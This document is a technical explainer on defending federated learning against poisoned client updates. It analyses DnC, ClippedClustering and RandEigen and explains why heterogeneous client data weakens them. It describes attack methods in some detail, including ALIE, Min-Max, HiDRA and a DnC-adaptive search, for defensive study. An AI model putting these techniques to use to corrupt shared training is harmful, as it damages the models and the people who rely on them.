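# Filtering poisoned updates in federated learning: how DnC and ClippedClustering work and why mixed client data defeats them

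## How federated learning combines updates, and how a client can poison them

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. A central server runs the training. Each participant, or client, uses its own data to compute an update and sends only that update to the server. The update is a list of numbers, one per model parameter, that describes a change to the model. The server merges the updates with an aggregation rule, most often a plain average. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google proposed the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) for the photos people take and the text they type on their phones, which are useful for training but often too private to collect.

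The server can't check how a client arrived at its update, so an attacker who controls a client can make it send any numbers. Poisoning means sending numbers meant to harm the model. Researchers often call a malicious client Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for a machine that may behave in any way. An honest client follows the protocol, however strange its data.

Researchers have proposed many aggregation rules meant to withstand malicious clients. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, proposed DnC (divide-and-conquer), which discards the updates that stand out along the direction of greatest spread. Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023), in *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*, proposed ClippedClustering, which caps the length of every update, groups the updates by direction and keeps the largest group. Both rules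 do well when clients hold similar data but much worse when the data differ.

### One round of training

Training runs in rounds. In each round, the server sends out the current model, each client computes an update on its own data and uploads it, and the server combines the updates to change the model. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr call the setting cross-silo when there are tens to hundreds of clients and all of them take part in every round, and cross-device when there may be millions of clients and the server picks a small sample for each round.

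There are two common schemes for what a client sends. In FedSGD (federated stochastic gradient descent) the client computes one gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise the model's error fastest. The server averages the gradients $g_1, \dots, g_n$ of the $n$ clients and takes a step the opposite way:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i$$

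Here $w_t$ stands for the model's parameters in round $t$ and $\eta$ for the step size. In FedAvg (federated averaging) the client takes many such steps by itself before it reports, and its update is the total change $\Delta_i$ between the model it received and the model it ended up with. The server adds the average change:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Delta_i$$

If every client takes exactly one step on all of its data, the two schemes coincide. (The original version gives clients with more data more weight. Most work on poisoning assumes datasets of equal size, so the weights drop out.)

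The reason to prefer FedAvg is that it needs less communication. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, McMahan and colleagues needed 3,750 rounds to reach 80 percent accuracy with FedSGD and 280 with FedAvg. They also listed corrupted updates from clients among the practical problems they did not address.

### Why a plain average fails

Suppose a model has a single parameter and five clients send the updates 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The average is 1.0. An attacker then takes over the client that would have sent 0.8. The other four updates add up to 4.2, so the average is $(4.2 + x)/5$, where $x$ is whatever the attacker chooses. With $x = -54.2$ the average becomes −10. The attacker can reach any other average the same way, and if there are more honest clients, it just has to send a more extreme value.

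Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that, for any weighted sum of the updates with no zero weights, one malicious client who knows the other updates can make the result equal any vector. An attacker who doesn't know them can't control the result exactly, but can still ruin the model by sending an enormous random vector.

The median does better here. With one malicious client, the sorted values are −54.2, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, so the median is still 1.0. It remains 1.0 if the attacker also takes over the client that would have sent 0.9 and sends −54.2 from both. With a third malicious client, it drops to −54.2. As long as most clients are honest, the median of a set of single numbers stays within the range of the honest values. Without that majority, the attacker can move it to any value.

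This limit applies to more than the median. If half of the updates equal 1 and the other half equal −1, a server that sees only the updates cannot tell which half came from honest clients. The literature therefore assumes that the number of malicious clients, $m$, is below half of $n$, and Shejwalkar and Houmansadr state that no robust rule can defeat poisoning otherwise. Some rules have a stricter limit. Krum, which Blanchard's group introduced, requires $2m + 2 < n$, which allows eight malicious clients out of 20. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) modifies a variant of Krum so that it works for every $m$ below $n/2$, the best possible threshold, which allows nine out of 20.

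An honest majority among all clients doesn't guarantee one in every round. If five of 20 clients are malicious and the server draws five clients at random each round, at least three of those drawn will be malicious in about 7 percent of rounds. The assumption of an honest majority would then fail in roughly 44 of 600 rounds. Li and colleagues avoid the problem by having all 20 clients take part in every round, which works in an experiment but would be impossible with a million phones.

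### What the attacker wants and knows

Untargeted poisoning lowers the model's accuracy on all kinds of inputs. Targeted poisoning makes the model fail on chosen inputs while it keeps working on the rest. In the best-known case, a backdoor, the model fails only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. The experiments behind DnC and ClippedClustering use untargeted poisoning.

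A malicious client can compute its update correctly from a corrupted dataset, which is called data poisoning, or edit the update itself, which is called model poisoning. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr concentrate on model poisoning because it is stronger. It lets the attacker send any vector, whereas it is hard to find a dataset that would produce that vector through ordinary training.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. Every client receives the current model, so the attacker always has that. The attacker may or may not see the honest clients' updates, and may or may not know which aggregation rule the server uses. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr test all four combinations. They concede that an attacker who knows both has limited practical significance, but testing against one is useful because it shows the worst case. An attacker who can't see the honest updates can still estimate them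 by training honestly on the malicious devices' data, since those devices hold ordinary data too. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how similar the clients are. An attack designed around the server's aggregation rule is called an adaptive attack.

The usual measure of damage is attack impact, the fall in the shared model's test accuracy in percentage points. Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model using FedSGD and a plain average, with similar data at every client, and it reached 82.35 percent accuracy. When five of the 20 clients added random noise to their updates, the model reached 10.00 percent, the same as random guessing among ten classes, so the attack impact was about 72 points.

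### The standard test attacks

That noise attack is the crudest of those commonly tested in this literature. It works because a plain average doesn't limit the size of any one contribution. In sign flipping, the malicious client reverses its own gradient to push the model towards higher error, which requires no knowledge of the other clients. In label flipping, a form of data poisoning, the client trains as usual but on examples with systematically wrong labels. This attack relies on the server being unable to see those examples.

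Inner product manipulation is a subtler attack that sends vectors opposing the average honest update. The inner product of two vectors is positive when they point in broadly the same direction and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions. Several aggregation rules had been proven to keep their output within some distance of the true gradient. In *Fall of Empires*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) noticed that a vector can be close to the true gradient and still point the wrong way, particularly late in training, when the gradient is short. Li and colleagues test a small version of the attack, which is hard to tell apart from honest updates by distance, and a very large one, which dominates an average.

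*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes an attack, ALIE for short, that shifts many parameters slightly and keeps each shift within the natural spread of the honest updates. The attacker can estimate that spread from the malicious clients' own data. Baruch and colleagues report that malicious clients making up 20 percent of the total were enough to cut a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by 50 percent.

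Min-Max and Min-Sum, two attacks by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, push the malicious update as far from the honest average as they can while limiting its distance from the honest updates. In Min-Max, it may lie no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates lie from each other. Min-Sum instead limits the sum of its squared distances to all the honest updates, which is stricter and keeps it closer to the average. A rule that rejects updates for being far away has to tolerate the distances between honest updates, and both attacks exploit this.

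### Earlier aggregation rules

Krum keeps the single update with the smallest total squared distance to its $n - m - 2$ nearest neighbours. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each parameter separately. For each parameter, the trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the largest and smallest values and averages the rest. The geometric median is the vector with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Centred clipping limits how far each update can be from the previous round's result, then averages the results.

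None of these is as safe as the five-client example might suggest. Xie and colleagues give a counterexample for the median, in which three honest updates are −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with an average of 0.1, and two malicious ones are −4 and −2. The median of the five is −0.1, which is an honest value but moves the model in the wrong direction. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2020) was the first systematic study of attacks that manipulate clients' models. It tested attacks on four recent methods that their inventors had claimed were robust, and the attacks substantially raised the error rates of the resulting models.

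The theory behind the rules also assumes that honest clients resemble one another. Blanchard and colleagues assume that each honest gradient is an independent sample from one distribution, centred on the true gradient. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) proves error bounds for the median and the trimmed mean under the assumption that the data points on all machines come from one distribution.

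### When clients hold different data

Clients' data are independent and identically distributed (IID) if each client's dataset is like a random sample from a common pool. The model's error on each dataset then matches the overall error on average. Otherwise, the data are non-IID, or heterogeneous. Photos on phones are an example, because one person photographs food, another photographs a dog, and neither collection resembles all the users' photos combined.

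Most experiments simulate heterogeneity by dividing up a standard dataset. McMahan and colleagues sorted 60,000 images of handwritten digits by label, cut them into 200 blocks of 300, and gave two blocks to each of 100 clients, so most clients had examples of only two digits. This slowed FedAvg even without poisoned updates. One FedAvg configuration reached 99 percent accuracy in 20 rounds with IID data but needed 229 rounds with the sorted data. FedSGD needed 626 rounds with IID data and 483 with the sorted data.

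Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, found splits of this kind somewhat unrealistic and used an adjustable one. They draw each client's class shares at random from a Dirichlet distribution. Its parameter, alpha, sets how uneven the shares are, ranging from a single class per client when alpha is near zero to almost the same mix for every client when alpha is large.

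Papers scale alpha differently. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) gives every class the full alpha as its weight in the draw, while Hsu and colleagues divide alpha evenly among the classes. If each of ten classes gets the full alpha = 0.1, a fairly typical client with 500 photos might hold 350 frogs, 120 trucks and 30 ships. Two photos picked at random from that client have about a 55 percent chance of showing the same class, which is also the average over all possible draws at this alpha. The average is 25 percent at alpha = 0.5, and a client with an even mix would have a 10 percent chance. Dividing alpha among the ten classes, as Hsu and colleagues do, makes clients far more lopsided, with an average of about 92 percent at alpha = 0.1 and 70 percent at 0.5.

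Li and colleagues also use alpha = 0.1, but they divide each class among the clients instead of drawing a mix for each client. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training photos of frogs, so an even split over 20 clients would give each client 250. At alpha = 0.1, a few clients get most of the frog photos, and each client has a 47 percent chance of drawing a share smaller than one photo. Every client in their experiment lacks some classes entirely.

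So the same alpha can mean different things in different papers. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* already treats 0.5 as severe. *Decoupling General and Personalized Knowledge in Federated Learning* (2024) points out that at a fixed alpha, clients differ more when the dataset has more classes. It also notes that with a small alpha, some clients can easily end up with nearly the same data, even though the clients as a whole vary greatly.

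Heterogeneous client data lowers accuracy even when every client is honest. In the most skewed splits that Hsu and colleagues tried, ordinary FedAvg reached only 30.1 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 86.0 percent for a model trained on all the data in one place. Attack impact is the drop from that lower accuracy, so a small impact on heterogeneous data can mean that there was little accuracy left to lose.

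## How DnC removes outlying updates, and what it guarantees

DnC assumes that clients hold similar data, so their honest updates form a fairly tight cluster and a malicious update has to lie outside it to do much harm. In each round, the server finds the direction in which the updates vary most, measures how far each update lies from the average along that direction, and discards the furthest ones.

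Researchers had already used this kind of analysis to find poisoned examples in centralised training. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr brought it to federated learning after their own attacks had beaten the existing rules. They concluded that distance-based rules are too permissive, and that rules that treat each parameter separately, such as the median and the trimmed mean, let an attacker shift the result a little in every parameter at once. Proofs that training converges didn't help much, because under their attacks it still converged, but to a poor model. They therefore made removing malicious updates the goal.

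### Why a direction shows more than a distance

Suppose 50 clients, ten of them malicious, each send an update with 10,000 parameters. Suppose also that each parameter varies independently among the honest clients, with a standard deviation of 1. These small differences add up, so each honest update lies about 100 (the square root of 10,000) from the honest average, and any two honest updates lie about 141 apart.

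The attacker can now put all ten malicious updates at a single point 100 away from the honest average. That point is also about 141 from every honest update, so a rule based only on distances does not flag it. The Min-Max attack relies on this. The ten updates shift the plain average by 20 towards that point.

Along the line from the honest average to that point, however, honest updates typically lie about 1 from the honest average, while the malicious ones lie 100 from it. The server isn't given this line, but the direction of greatest spread across all the updates is close to it, because ten of them sit together at one distant point.

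### The algorithm

Let $g_1, \dots, g_n$ be the updates of a round, each with $d$ parameters. DnC works as follows:

1. The server picks $b$ of the $d$ parameters at random and keeps only those entries of each update. Call the shortened updates $\tilde g_1, \dots, \tilde g_n$.
2. It computes their average $\mu$ and subtracts it from each of them, which centres the set on zero.
3. It finds the direction of greatest spread, which is the vector $v$ of length 1 that makes the sum of $\langle \tilde g_i - \mu, v\rangle^2$ over all clients as large as possible. In linear algebra, $v$ is the top right singular vector of the table that has one centred update in each row.
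4. It gives each client the score $s_i = \langle \tilde g_i - \mu, v\rangle^2$, the squared length of the client's projection on $v$.
5. It drops the $c \cdot m$ clients with the highest scores and notes who is left.
6. It repeats steps 1 to 5 a set number of times, with a fresh random choice of parameters each time, and keeps only the clients who survived every repetition.
7. It averages the full updates of these clients.

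The scoring line in the printed algorithm uses the full update $g_i$ instead of the shortened one. This must be an error, because $g_i$ has $d$ entries while $\mu$ and $v$ have only $b$, so the inner product would be undefined.

In an example small enough to work by hand, four honest clients and one malicious client each send an update with two parameters, so the server can skip the sampling. The average of the five updates is (0.6, 0).

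| Client | Update | Update minus average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (1, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.16 |
| Honest | (1, −0.2) | (0.4, −0.2) | 0.16 |
| Honest | (1.2, 0) | (0.6, 0) | 0.36 |
| Honest | (0.8, 0) | (0.2, 0) | 0.04 |
| Malicious | (−1, 0) | (−1.6, 0) | 2.56 |

The squared deviations add up to 3.28 in the first parameter and 0.08 in the second, and the two parameters don't vary together, so the direction of greatest spread is (1, 0). Each score is the square of the first entry of the centred update. The malicious client's score is 2.56, out of a total of 3.28. With $m = 1$ and $c = 1$, the server drops that client, and the average of the rest is (1, 0), the same as if only the honest clients had taken part.

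### What the parameters do

DnC takes the number of malicious clients, $m$, as an input, and in practice the server has to estimate it. In the example, an estimate of 2 would make the server also drop the honest update (1.2, 0), giving about (0.93, 0). Underestimating $m$ does more damage. If a second malicious client also sends (−1, 0) and the server still assumes there is only one, it drops one of the two and ends up at (0.6, 0), which is as bad as the plain average with a single attacker.

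The filtering fraction $c$ sets how many updates the server drops for each assumed malicious client. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr set it to 1 in their tests where clients had similar data, so the server dropped one update per assumed malicious client. The server drops that many in every round, even if no one is attacking. When clients have similar data, dropping honest updates does almost no harm, because those updates are nearly interchangeable.

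A fixed $m$ works less well when the server draws a few clients per round. If 10 of 50 clients are malicious and the server draws 10 at random, it gets two malicious clients on average but three or more in about 31 percent of rounds. If it drops two updates per round, at least one malicious update remains in the average in each of those rounds.

The sample size $b$ keeps the computation manageable. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr sampled 10,000 parameters, and they say common models in federated learning have around a million. Almost any sample of that size will reveal an attack that changes most parameters a little, but it usually misses an attack that changes a single parameter by a huge amount, because it has a 1 percent chance of including that parameter. When the sample misses the parameter, the malicious updates can look average, and DnC then averages the full updates, including the huge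 value. None of the attacks in the DnC tests worked this way, although Shejwalkar and Houmansadr describe earlier research on this kind of single-parameter attack.

Repeating the procedure partly helps, because a client that stands out in any one of the samples is removed. But each repetition can remove different honest clients. With 50 clients, $m = 10$ and $c = 1$, five repetitions could in principle discard everyone. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr ran a single repetition in all their reported tests, so the tests don't show how well it works to keep only the clients that survive every repetition.

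### What Lemma 1 guarantees

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr back DnC with a result, their Lemma 1, that they take from earlier research on poisoned datasets. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of updates that are malicious, $\mu_B$ the mean of the honest updates and $\mu_M$ the mean of the malicious ones. Let $\sigma^2$ be an upper limit on the variance within each group, in whatever direction that variance is greatest. The lemma states that the top direction separates the two groups if

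$$\lVert \mu_B - \mu_M \rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

The reasoning has two steps. First, a gap between the two means adds variance along the line that connects them, equal to $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$ times the squared gap. At the limit in the lemma and with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, this is 4.8σ², while the groups' own variance is at most σ² in any direction, so the direction of greatest spread must be close to that line's direction. Second, by Chebyshev's inequality, at most a share ε of a group with variance σ² lies more than $\sigma/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ (2.2σ at $\varepsilon = 0.2$) from the group's mean. If the means are far enough apart, a threshold therefore fits between the groups.

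For $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the condition requires a distance of at least $\sqrt{30}\,\sigma$, or about 5.5σ. If a fifth of the updates are malicious and lie 5.5σ from the honest mean, they shift the plain average by a fifth of that distance, about 1.1σ. The guarantee does not cover attacks that cause a smaller shift. In general, the smallest shift it covers is $\sqrt{6\varepsilon}\,\sigma$, which falls to about 0.55σ if 5 percent of clients are malicious.

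"Separates" here means only that some threshold exists for which less than a fraction ε of the honest updates score above it and less than a fraction ε of the malicious ones score below it. With 80 honest and 20 malicious clients, up to 15 honest updates may lie above the threshold and up to three malicious ones below it. The lemma doesn't determine how the updates above the threshold rank among themselves, so it doesn't guarantee that the 20 highest scores belong to the 20 malicious clients.

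The constant 6 is also slightly too small when a fifth of the updates are malicious, because the printed proof leaves out a term that is negligible only for small ε. In one counterexample, all updates lie on a line. 22 percent of the honest updates are 1.88σ from the honest mean, on the side away from the malicious updates, and 22 percent of the malicious updates are 1.88σ from their own mean, on the side nearer the honest ones. The rest of each group is 0.53σ from its mean, on the other side. The means are 5.5σ apart, as the lemma requires, but no threshold keeps both errors under 20 percent. The figures of 5.5σ and 1.1σ are still useful as a rough guide because the shortfall is small.

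The size of σ depends on the number of clients as well as on how much they differ. For the 40 honest clients with 10,000 independent parameters, the standard deviation is 1 in any direction chosen beforehand. But in the direction from the average to one honest client, that client is 100 away, which alone gives a standard deviation of about 16 over the 40 updates. The largest standard deviation in any direction is about 17, so the lemma requires a distance of about 92. The attack, at a distance of 100, only just exceeds this.

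### Below the limit

The condition in Lemma 1 is sufficient but not necessary. In the five-client example, the honest updates have a variance of 0.02 in every direction, so the lemma covers malicious updates at least 0.77 away from (1, 0). This includes the update (−1, 0), which was 2 away. If the attacker sends (0.3, 0) instead, at a distance of 0.7, the lemma no longer guarantees its removal, but DnC still gives it the highest score, 0.31 against 0.12 for the next, and drops it.

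If the attacker sends (0.7, 0), DnC removes an honest update instead of the malicious one. The average of the five updates is now (0.94, 0), so the malicious update scores 0.058 and the honest update (1.2, 0) scores 0.068. The server drops the honest one and gets (0.875, 0), which is further from the right answer than the plain average. The damage is still modest, because the result points in the right direction and is only an eighth shorter than the right answer.

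Shejwalkar and Houmansadr argue that this holds generally, and that malicious updates close enough that the lemma doesn't apply have no effect on the model's accuracy. Whether such updates are harmless depends on how long the honest average is compared with σ. If it is shorter than about 1.1σ, which is most likely late in training, a fifth of the clients could cancel or even reverse it with updates that the lemma doesn't cover.

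Shejwalkar and Houmansadr recorded what share of the malicious updates DnC let through during training and how far these updates were from the honest mean, relative to the length of that mean. On CIFAR-10, DnC filtered out the malicious updates of every attack except the one designed against it, which got through only by staying close to the honest updates. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, ALIE partly evaded DnC even though its updates were far from the honest mean, but it did no harm. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr suspect that the attack pushed in a direction that doesn't matter for MNIST. If so, the small loss of accuracy in that case is due more to a badly aimed attack than to DnC.

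### An attack designed against DnC

A new defence usually does well against attacks that predate it, so the adaptive attack is the more informative test. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr gave the attacker every honest update and full knowledge of DnC, except its random choice of parameters. The attacker computes the average honest update, picks a harmful direction, and moves all the malicious updates the same distance in that direction. The attacker then searches, in ever smaller steps, for the greatest distance at which DnC still keeps the malicious updates. If the search succeeds, the server has to drop honest updates in their place, as it did with (0.7, 0) in the example.

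The attacker chooses among three harmful directions. The first is the opposite of the honest average. The second moves every parameter by the same amount, with the opposite sign to the honest average. The third moves each parameter in proportion to how much the honest clients' updates differ on it. When Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attacked Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that averages several updates, on CIFAR-10, the third direction reduced accuracy by 36.8 points and the other two by 14.2 and 16.3.

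An attack that tries three directions and makes all malicious updates identical may not be the worst DnC could face, so its impact is best read as a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve.

### Results on similar data

In their main tests, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr divided three datasets evenly and at random among clients. They gave 50 clients 1,000 CIFAR-10 photos each, 100 clients 600 MNIST digits each, and 80 clients 2,000 records each from Purchase, a set of shopping records in 100 classes. On CIFAR-10 they trained two image models, Alexnet and VGG11. The clients sent gradients, as in FedSGD. The attacker controlled 20 percent of the clients, and these malicious clients knew all the honest updates.

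The table compares DnC with whichever earlier rule had the highest accuracy under its most damaging attack. AFA (adaptive federated averaging) drops updates whose direction differs too much from that of a weighted average. Impacts are in percentage points.

| Task | Accuracy with DnC, no attack | Largest impact on DnC | Best earlier rule | Largest impact on that rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Alexnet | 67.6% | 6.1 | Multi-Krum | 36.8 |
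| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 75.5% | 6.3 | Multi-Krum | 32.5 |
| Purchase | 92.0% | 1.8 | AFA | 3.4 |
| MNIST | 96.2% | 1.9 | AFA | 2.5 |

In all four cases the adaptive attack hurt DnC most. Under this attack, DnC kept 61.5 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with Alexnet, about twice the 30.8 percent that Multi-Krum kept under its worst attack. The other attacks, including Min-Max and Min-Sum, lowered DnC's accuracy on this task by at most 4.3 points. Dropping a fifth of the updates did not visibly reduce accuracy. Without an attack, the trimmed mean reached 67.7 percent on the same task.

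On the two easier tasks, DnC barely improved on AFA. It kept 90.2 percent accuracy on Purchase, compared with 88.3 for AFA, and 94.3 percent on MNIST, compared with 94.0. The paper's introduction reports larger gains, with impact falling from 11.6 to 1.8 on Purchase and from 4.4 to 1.9 on MNIST. But 11.6 and 4.4 match the results for the median, which did worse than AFA on both datasets. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's abstract describes DnC as 2.5 to 12 times more resilient than earlier rules. Dividing the largest impact on the best earlier rule by the largest impact on DnC gives ratios from about 1.3 to 6 across the four tasks.

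In another test, the server drew 10 of the 50 CIFAR-10 clients in each round. Accuracy fell less under every rule, because the attacker can't corrupt every round to the same degree. With DnC, it fell by at most 3.4 points for Alexnet and 4.1 for VGG11, compared with 14.0 and 8.7 for the best earlier rule.

These figures all come from data divided evenly among clients. DnC did far worse against the best-informed attackers on FEMNIST, a dataset of characters handwritten by many people.

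### The cost of finding the top direction

DnC samples parameters at random in step 1 because step 3 would take too long on all of them. The standard way to find the direction of greatest spread is to build a table of how every parameter varies with every other one and compute its leading eigenvector. For a million parameters, the table has a trillion entries. The computing time grows with the cube of the number of parameters. Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, estimate that one core of a desktop processor needs about 150 seconds for 10,000 parameters. At that rate, a million parameters would take nearly five years for a single round of training.

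Shejwalkar and Houmansadr conclude that the server can't run DnC on full updates, but it can if there are few clients. Fifty updates can differ from their average in at most 49 independent directions, however many parameters they have, so the server can work with the inner products between pairs of updates instead of a much larger table comparing every pair of parameters. For 50 clients and a million parameters, this takes about 2.5 billion multiplications, which a server can do in seconds. Choudhary and colleagues also mention approximate methods whose running time grows with $n^2 d$ instead of $d^3$, for $n$ clients and $d$ parameters. A server with a few dozen clients could thus run DnC without sampling, so it would no longer miss attacks on a single parameter that the sample left out. The calculation is less practical with thousands of clients or billions of parameters.

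### Filters that work in chunks

DnC is a simpler relative of a group of statistical filters that have much stronger guarantees. Those filters also remove updates along the direction of greatest spread, but they recompute the direction after each removal and stop once the remaining spread is no larger than honest updates would produce. This limits the attacker's influence to an amount that doesn't grow with the number of parameters. For the median and the trimmed mean, the limit grows with the square root of that number, which is a factor of 1,000 for a model with a million parameters.

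To reduce the computation these filters need, researchers split each update into chunks of, for example, 1,000 parameters, filter each chunk separately and recombine the results. Choudhary and colleagues showed that chunking removes the filters' advantage. Their attack, HiDRA, adds to each chunk a shift just small enough to pass the filter. Each shift is harmless alone, but the combined shift grows with the square root of the number of chunks. The CIFAR-10 model they tested had 1.7 million parameters, or about 1,700 chunks, which makes the combined shift roughly 41 times the shift in a single chunk.

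HiDRA was tested on two filters, Filtering and No-Regret, with 100 clients that held similar data, 20 percent of them malicious. Under Filtering, accuracy fell from 94 to 7 percent on MNIST and by 62 points on CIFAR-10. Earlier attacks lowered it by less than 5 points in the same setting. An attacker who saw only the malicious clients' data still lowered accuracy by 86 points on MNIST, but by only 26 on CIFAR-10.

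Choudhary and colleagues left DnC out of these training tests because they don't consider it a strong filter. It computes the top direction once and doesn't recompute it after removing the outliers, so if the malicious updates don't all stand out along that direction, some can remain. The attack would also need to be adapted for DnC, which doesn't work in chunks but decides once per client whether to keep or drop the whole update.

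Choudhary and colleagues confirmed this in a separate check on 1,000 parameters of CIFAR-10 gradients, again with 20 percent malicious clients. DnC missed all but one of the malicious updates, and the attacker could make the resulting error as large as desired. DnC's authors had not published their code, so Choudhary and colleagues wrote their own and asked one of those authors whether it was correct. The check covers a single aggregation step, so it doesn't measure the accuracy of a trained model, but it does show that the 6.1 points in the CIFAR-10 tests were the impact of only one family of attacks. More repetitions wouldn't solve the problem, because each one makes the same single pass over a different sample. The server would have to recompute the direction after each removal.

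### Repeated filtering at lower cost

Choudhary and colleagues argued that the computation needed to find the top direction is hard to avoid in any deterministic filter with a strong guarantee, and they suggested randomised filters as one possible solution. Two of the three then helped develop RandEigen, which *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) describes as the first filter to combine a strong guarantee with quasi-linear running time. This means its running time grows only slightly faster than the total size of the updates.

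Like DnC, RandEigen shortens the updates, but it makes each entry of a shortened update a random mixture of all the original parameters, so no parameter drops out entirely. These mixtures roughly preserve the distances between updates. With the settings that Lee and colleagues used, a million parameters shrink to about 1,400 numbers. The server then finds the top direction by an approximate method, removes each update with a probability that rises with its distance from the average along that direction, and repeats the process with the remaining updates. It stops once the greatest spread hardly changes between repetitions. Earlier filters needed a threshold based on how much honest updates normally vary, but the server may have no clean data for estimating that variation, and HiDRA is designed to stay just below the threshold. RandEigen needs neither the threshold nor the chunks, although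 like DnC it takes the share of malicious clients as an input.

In tests with 20 percent malicious clients, RandEigen reached 93.4 percent accuracy on MNIST under the HiDRA attack, compared with 9.8 percent for Filtering. With no attack, RandEigen reached 94.5 percent. Lee and colleagues also trained BERT, a language model, to classify text as positive or negative. Under HiDRA, its accuracy was 92.7 percent with RandEigen and 43.7 percent with Filtering. On the image tasks, one round of aggregation took between two and three seconds with RandEigen, while Filtering took more than 30 seconds even with chunks.

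DnC's guarantee covers cases in which at most one client in twelve is malicious, fewer than in the tests, and it applies to the average outcome over the filter's random choices. It also assumes that the honest updates are stable, meaning that their average hardly changes when a limited share of them is removed. Under these conditions, the error is at most $\sqrt{20}\,(2/\varepsilon + 2)$ times the honest standard deviation. This bound does not depend on $d$, but it is about 116 standard deviations when one client in twelve is malicious, and it grows as the share of attackers falls. At 1 percent it is about 900, close to the factor of 1,000 that the weaker rules incur with a million parameters, ignoring constants. One safeguard stops the filter when fewer than $(1 - 5\varepsilon)n$ updates remain, but it has no effect at the 20 percent used in the tests because that threshold is then zero.

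The evidence for RandEigen, like the evidence for DnC, is mainly experimental. Lee and colleagues compared RandEigen with Filtering, No-Regret and a plain average, but not with DnC, so it is unclear how much of the improvement a server that already uses DnC would see.

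## How clustering by direction works, and what clipping adds

ClippedClustering caps the length of updates and groups them by direction. Li, Ngai and Voigt added the cap. The grouping comes from research on how to train several models when no single model suits every client.

*Clustered Federated Learning* (Sattler, Müller and Samek, 2019) gives the example of a classifier that predicts which faces people find attractive. If half of the clients find glasses attractive and the other half don't, no single model can suit both halves. Training one model for each half would work better, but the server can't access the clients' data, so it has to infer from their updates which clients belong together.

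### Why different data gives different directions

Sattler and colleagues compare updates by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(g_i, g_j) = \frac{\langle g_i, g_j\rangle}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_j\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 if two updates point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The formula divides by the updates' lengths, so only their directions affect the result.

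Suppose the clients train one model together until it stops improving, so that the average gradient is zero. Let $G_1$ and $G_2$ be the gradients of the two halves and $a_1$ and $a_2$ their shares of the data. Then

$$a_1 G_1 + a_2 G_2 = 0$$

If both gradients are zero, the model suits everyone. Otherwise $G_1 = -(a_2/a_1)\,G_2$, so the two halves' gradients point in exactly opposite directions. The similarity is then 1 between clients from the same half and −1 between clients from different halves.

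The argument holds only once training has stalled, so the server waits until then to consider splitting the clients. It splits them if the average update is close to zero but some individual updates are still long, and keeps them together if the individual updates have shrunk too.

In practice a client has limited data, so its gradient differs from the one unlimited data of the same kind would give. Let γ be the length of this error relative to the length of the true gradient. Sattler and colleagues prove that, when there are two kinds of data, clients with the same kind of data have a similarity of at least $1 - 2\gamma^2$, and clients with different kinds have a similarity of at most $-(1 - 2\gamma^2)$. Both limits reach zero at a γ of about 0.71, and from there the result no longer guarantees a gap between the two groups.

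That is the worst case, in which two clients' errors point in the most misleading directions. In a model with many parameters, independent random errors are nearly at right angles, so two clients with the same kind of data have a similarity of about $1/(1+\gamma^2)$, which is 0.99 for γ = 0.1, 0.5 for γ = 1 and 0.1 for γ = 3. In simulations with random errors, Sattler and colleagues could nearly always separate the clients even when the errors were longer than the true gradients.

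They also tested the method on image models with 20 clients in four groups, where each group had a different pair of labels swapped. About ten rounds of training were enough for a correct split on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each client needed only 20 images on MNIST but around 500 on CIFAR-10. The split was clearer when the server compared the clients' total weight changes after local training, as in FedAvg, than when it compared gradients.

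### From several models to a defence

Sattler and colleagues had already listed malicious clients as one reason why a single model might not suit everyone. In *On the Byzantine Robustness of Clustered Federated Learning* (2020), Sattler, Müller, Wiegand and Samek turned the method into a defence. The server no longer trains a model for each group. It keeps the largest group and ignores the rest, on the assumption that most clients are honest. Li and colleagues describe the rule as follows:

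1. The server computes the cosine distance, $1 - \cos(g_i, g_j)$, between every pair of updates. It runs from 0 for the same direction to 2 for opposite directions.
2. It starts with each client in a group of its own.
3. It merges the two groups whose members are closest on average, and repeats this until two groups remain. Statisticians call this agglomerative clustering with average linkage.
4. It averages the updates in the larger group.

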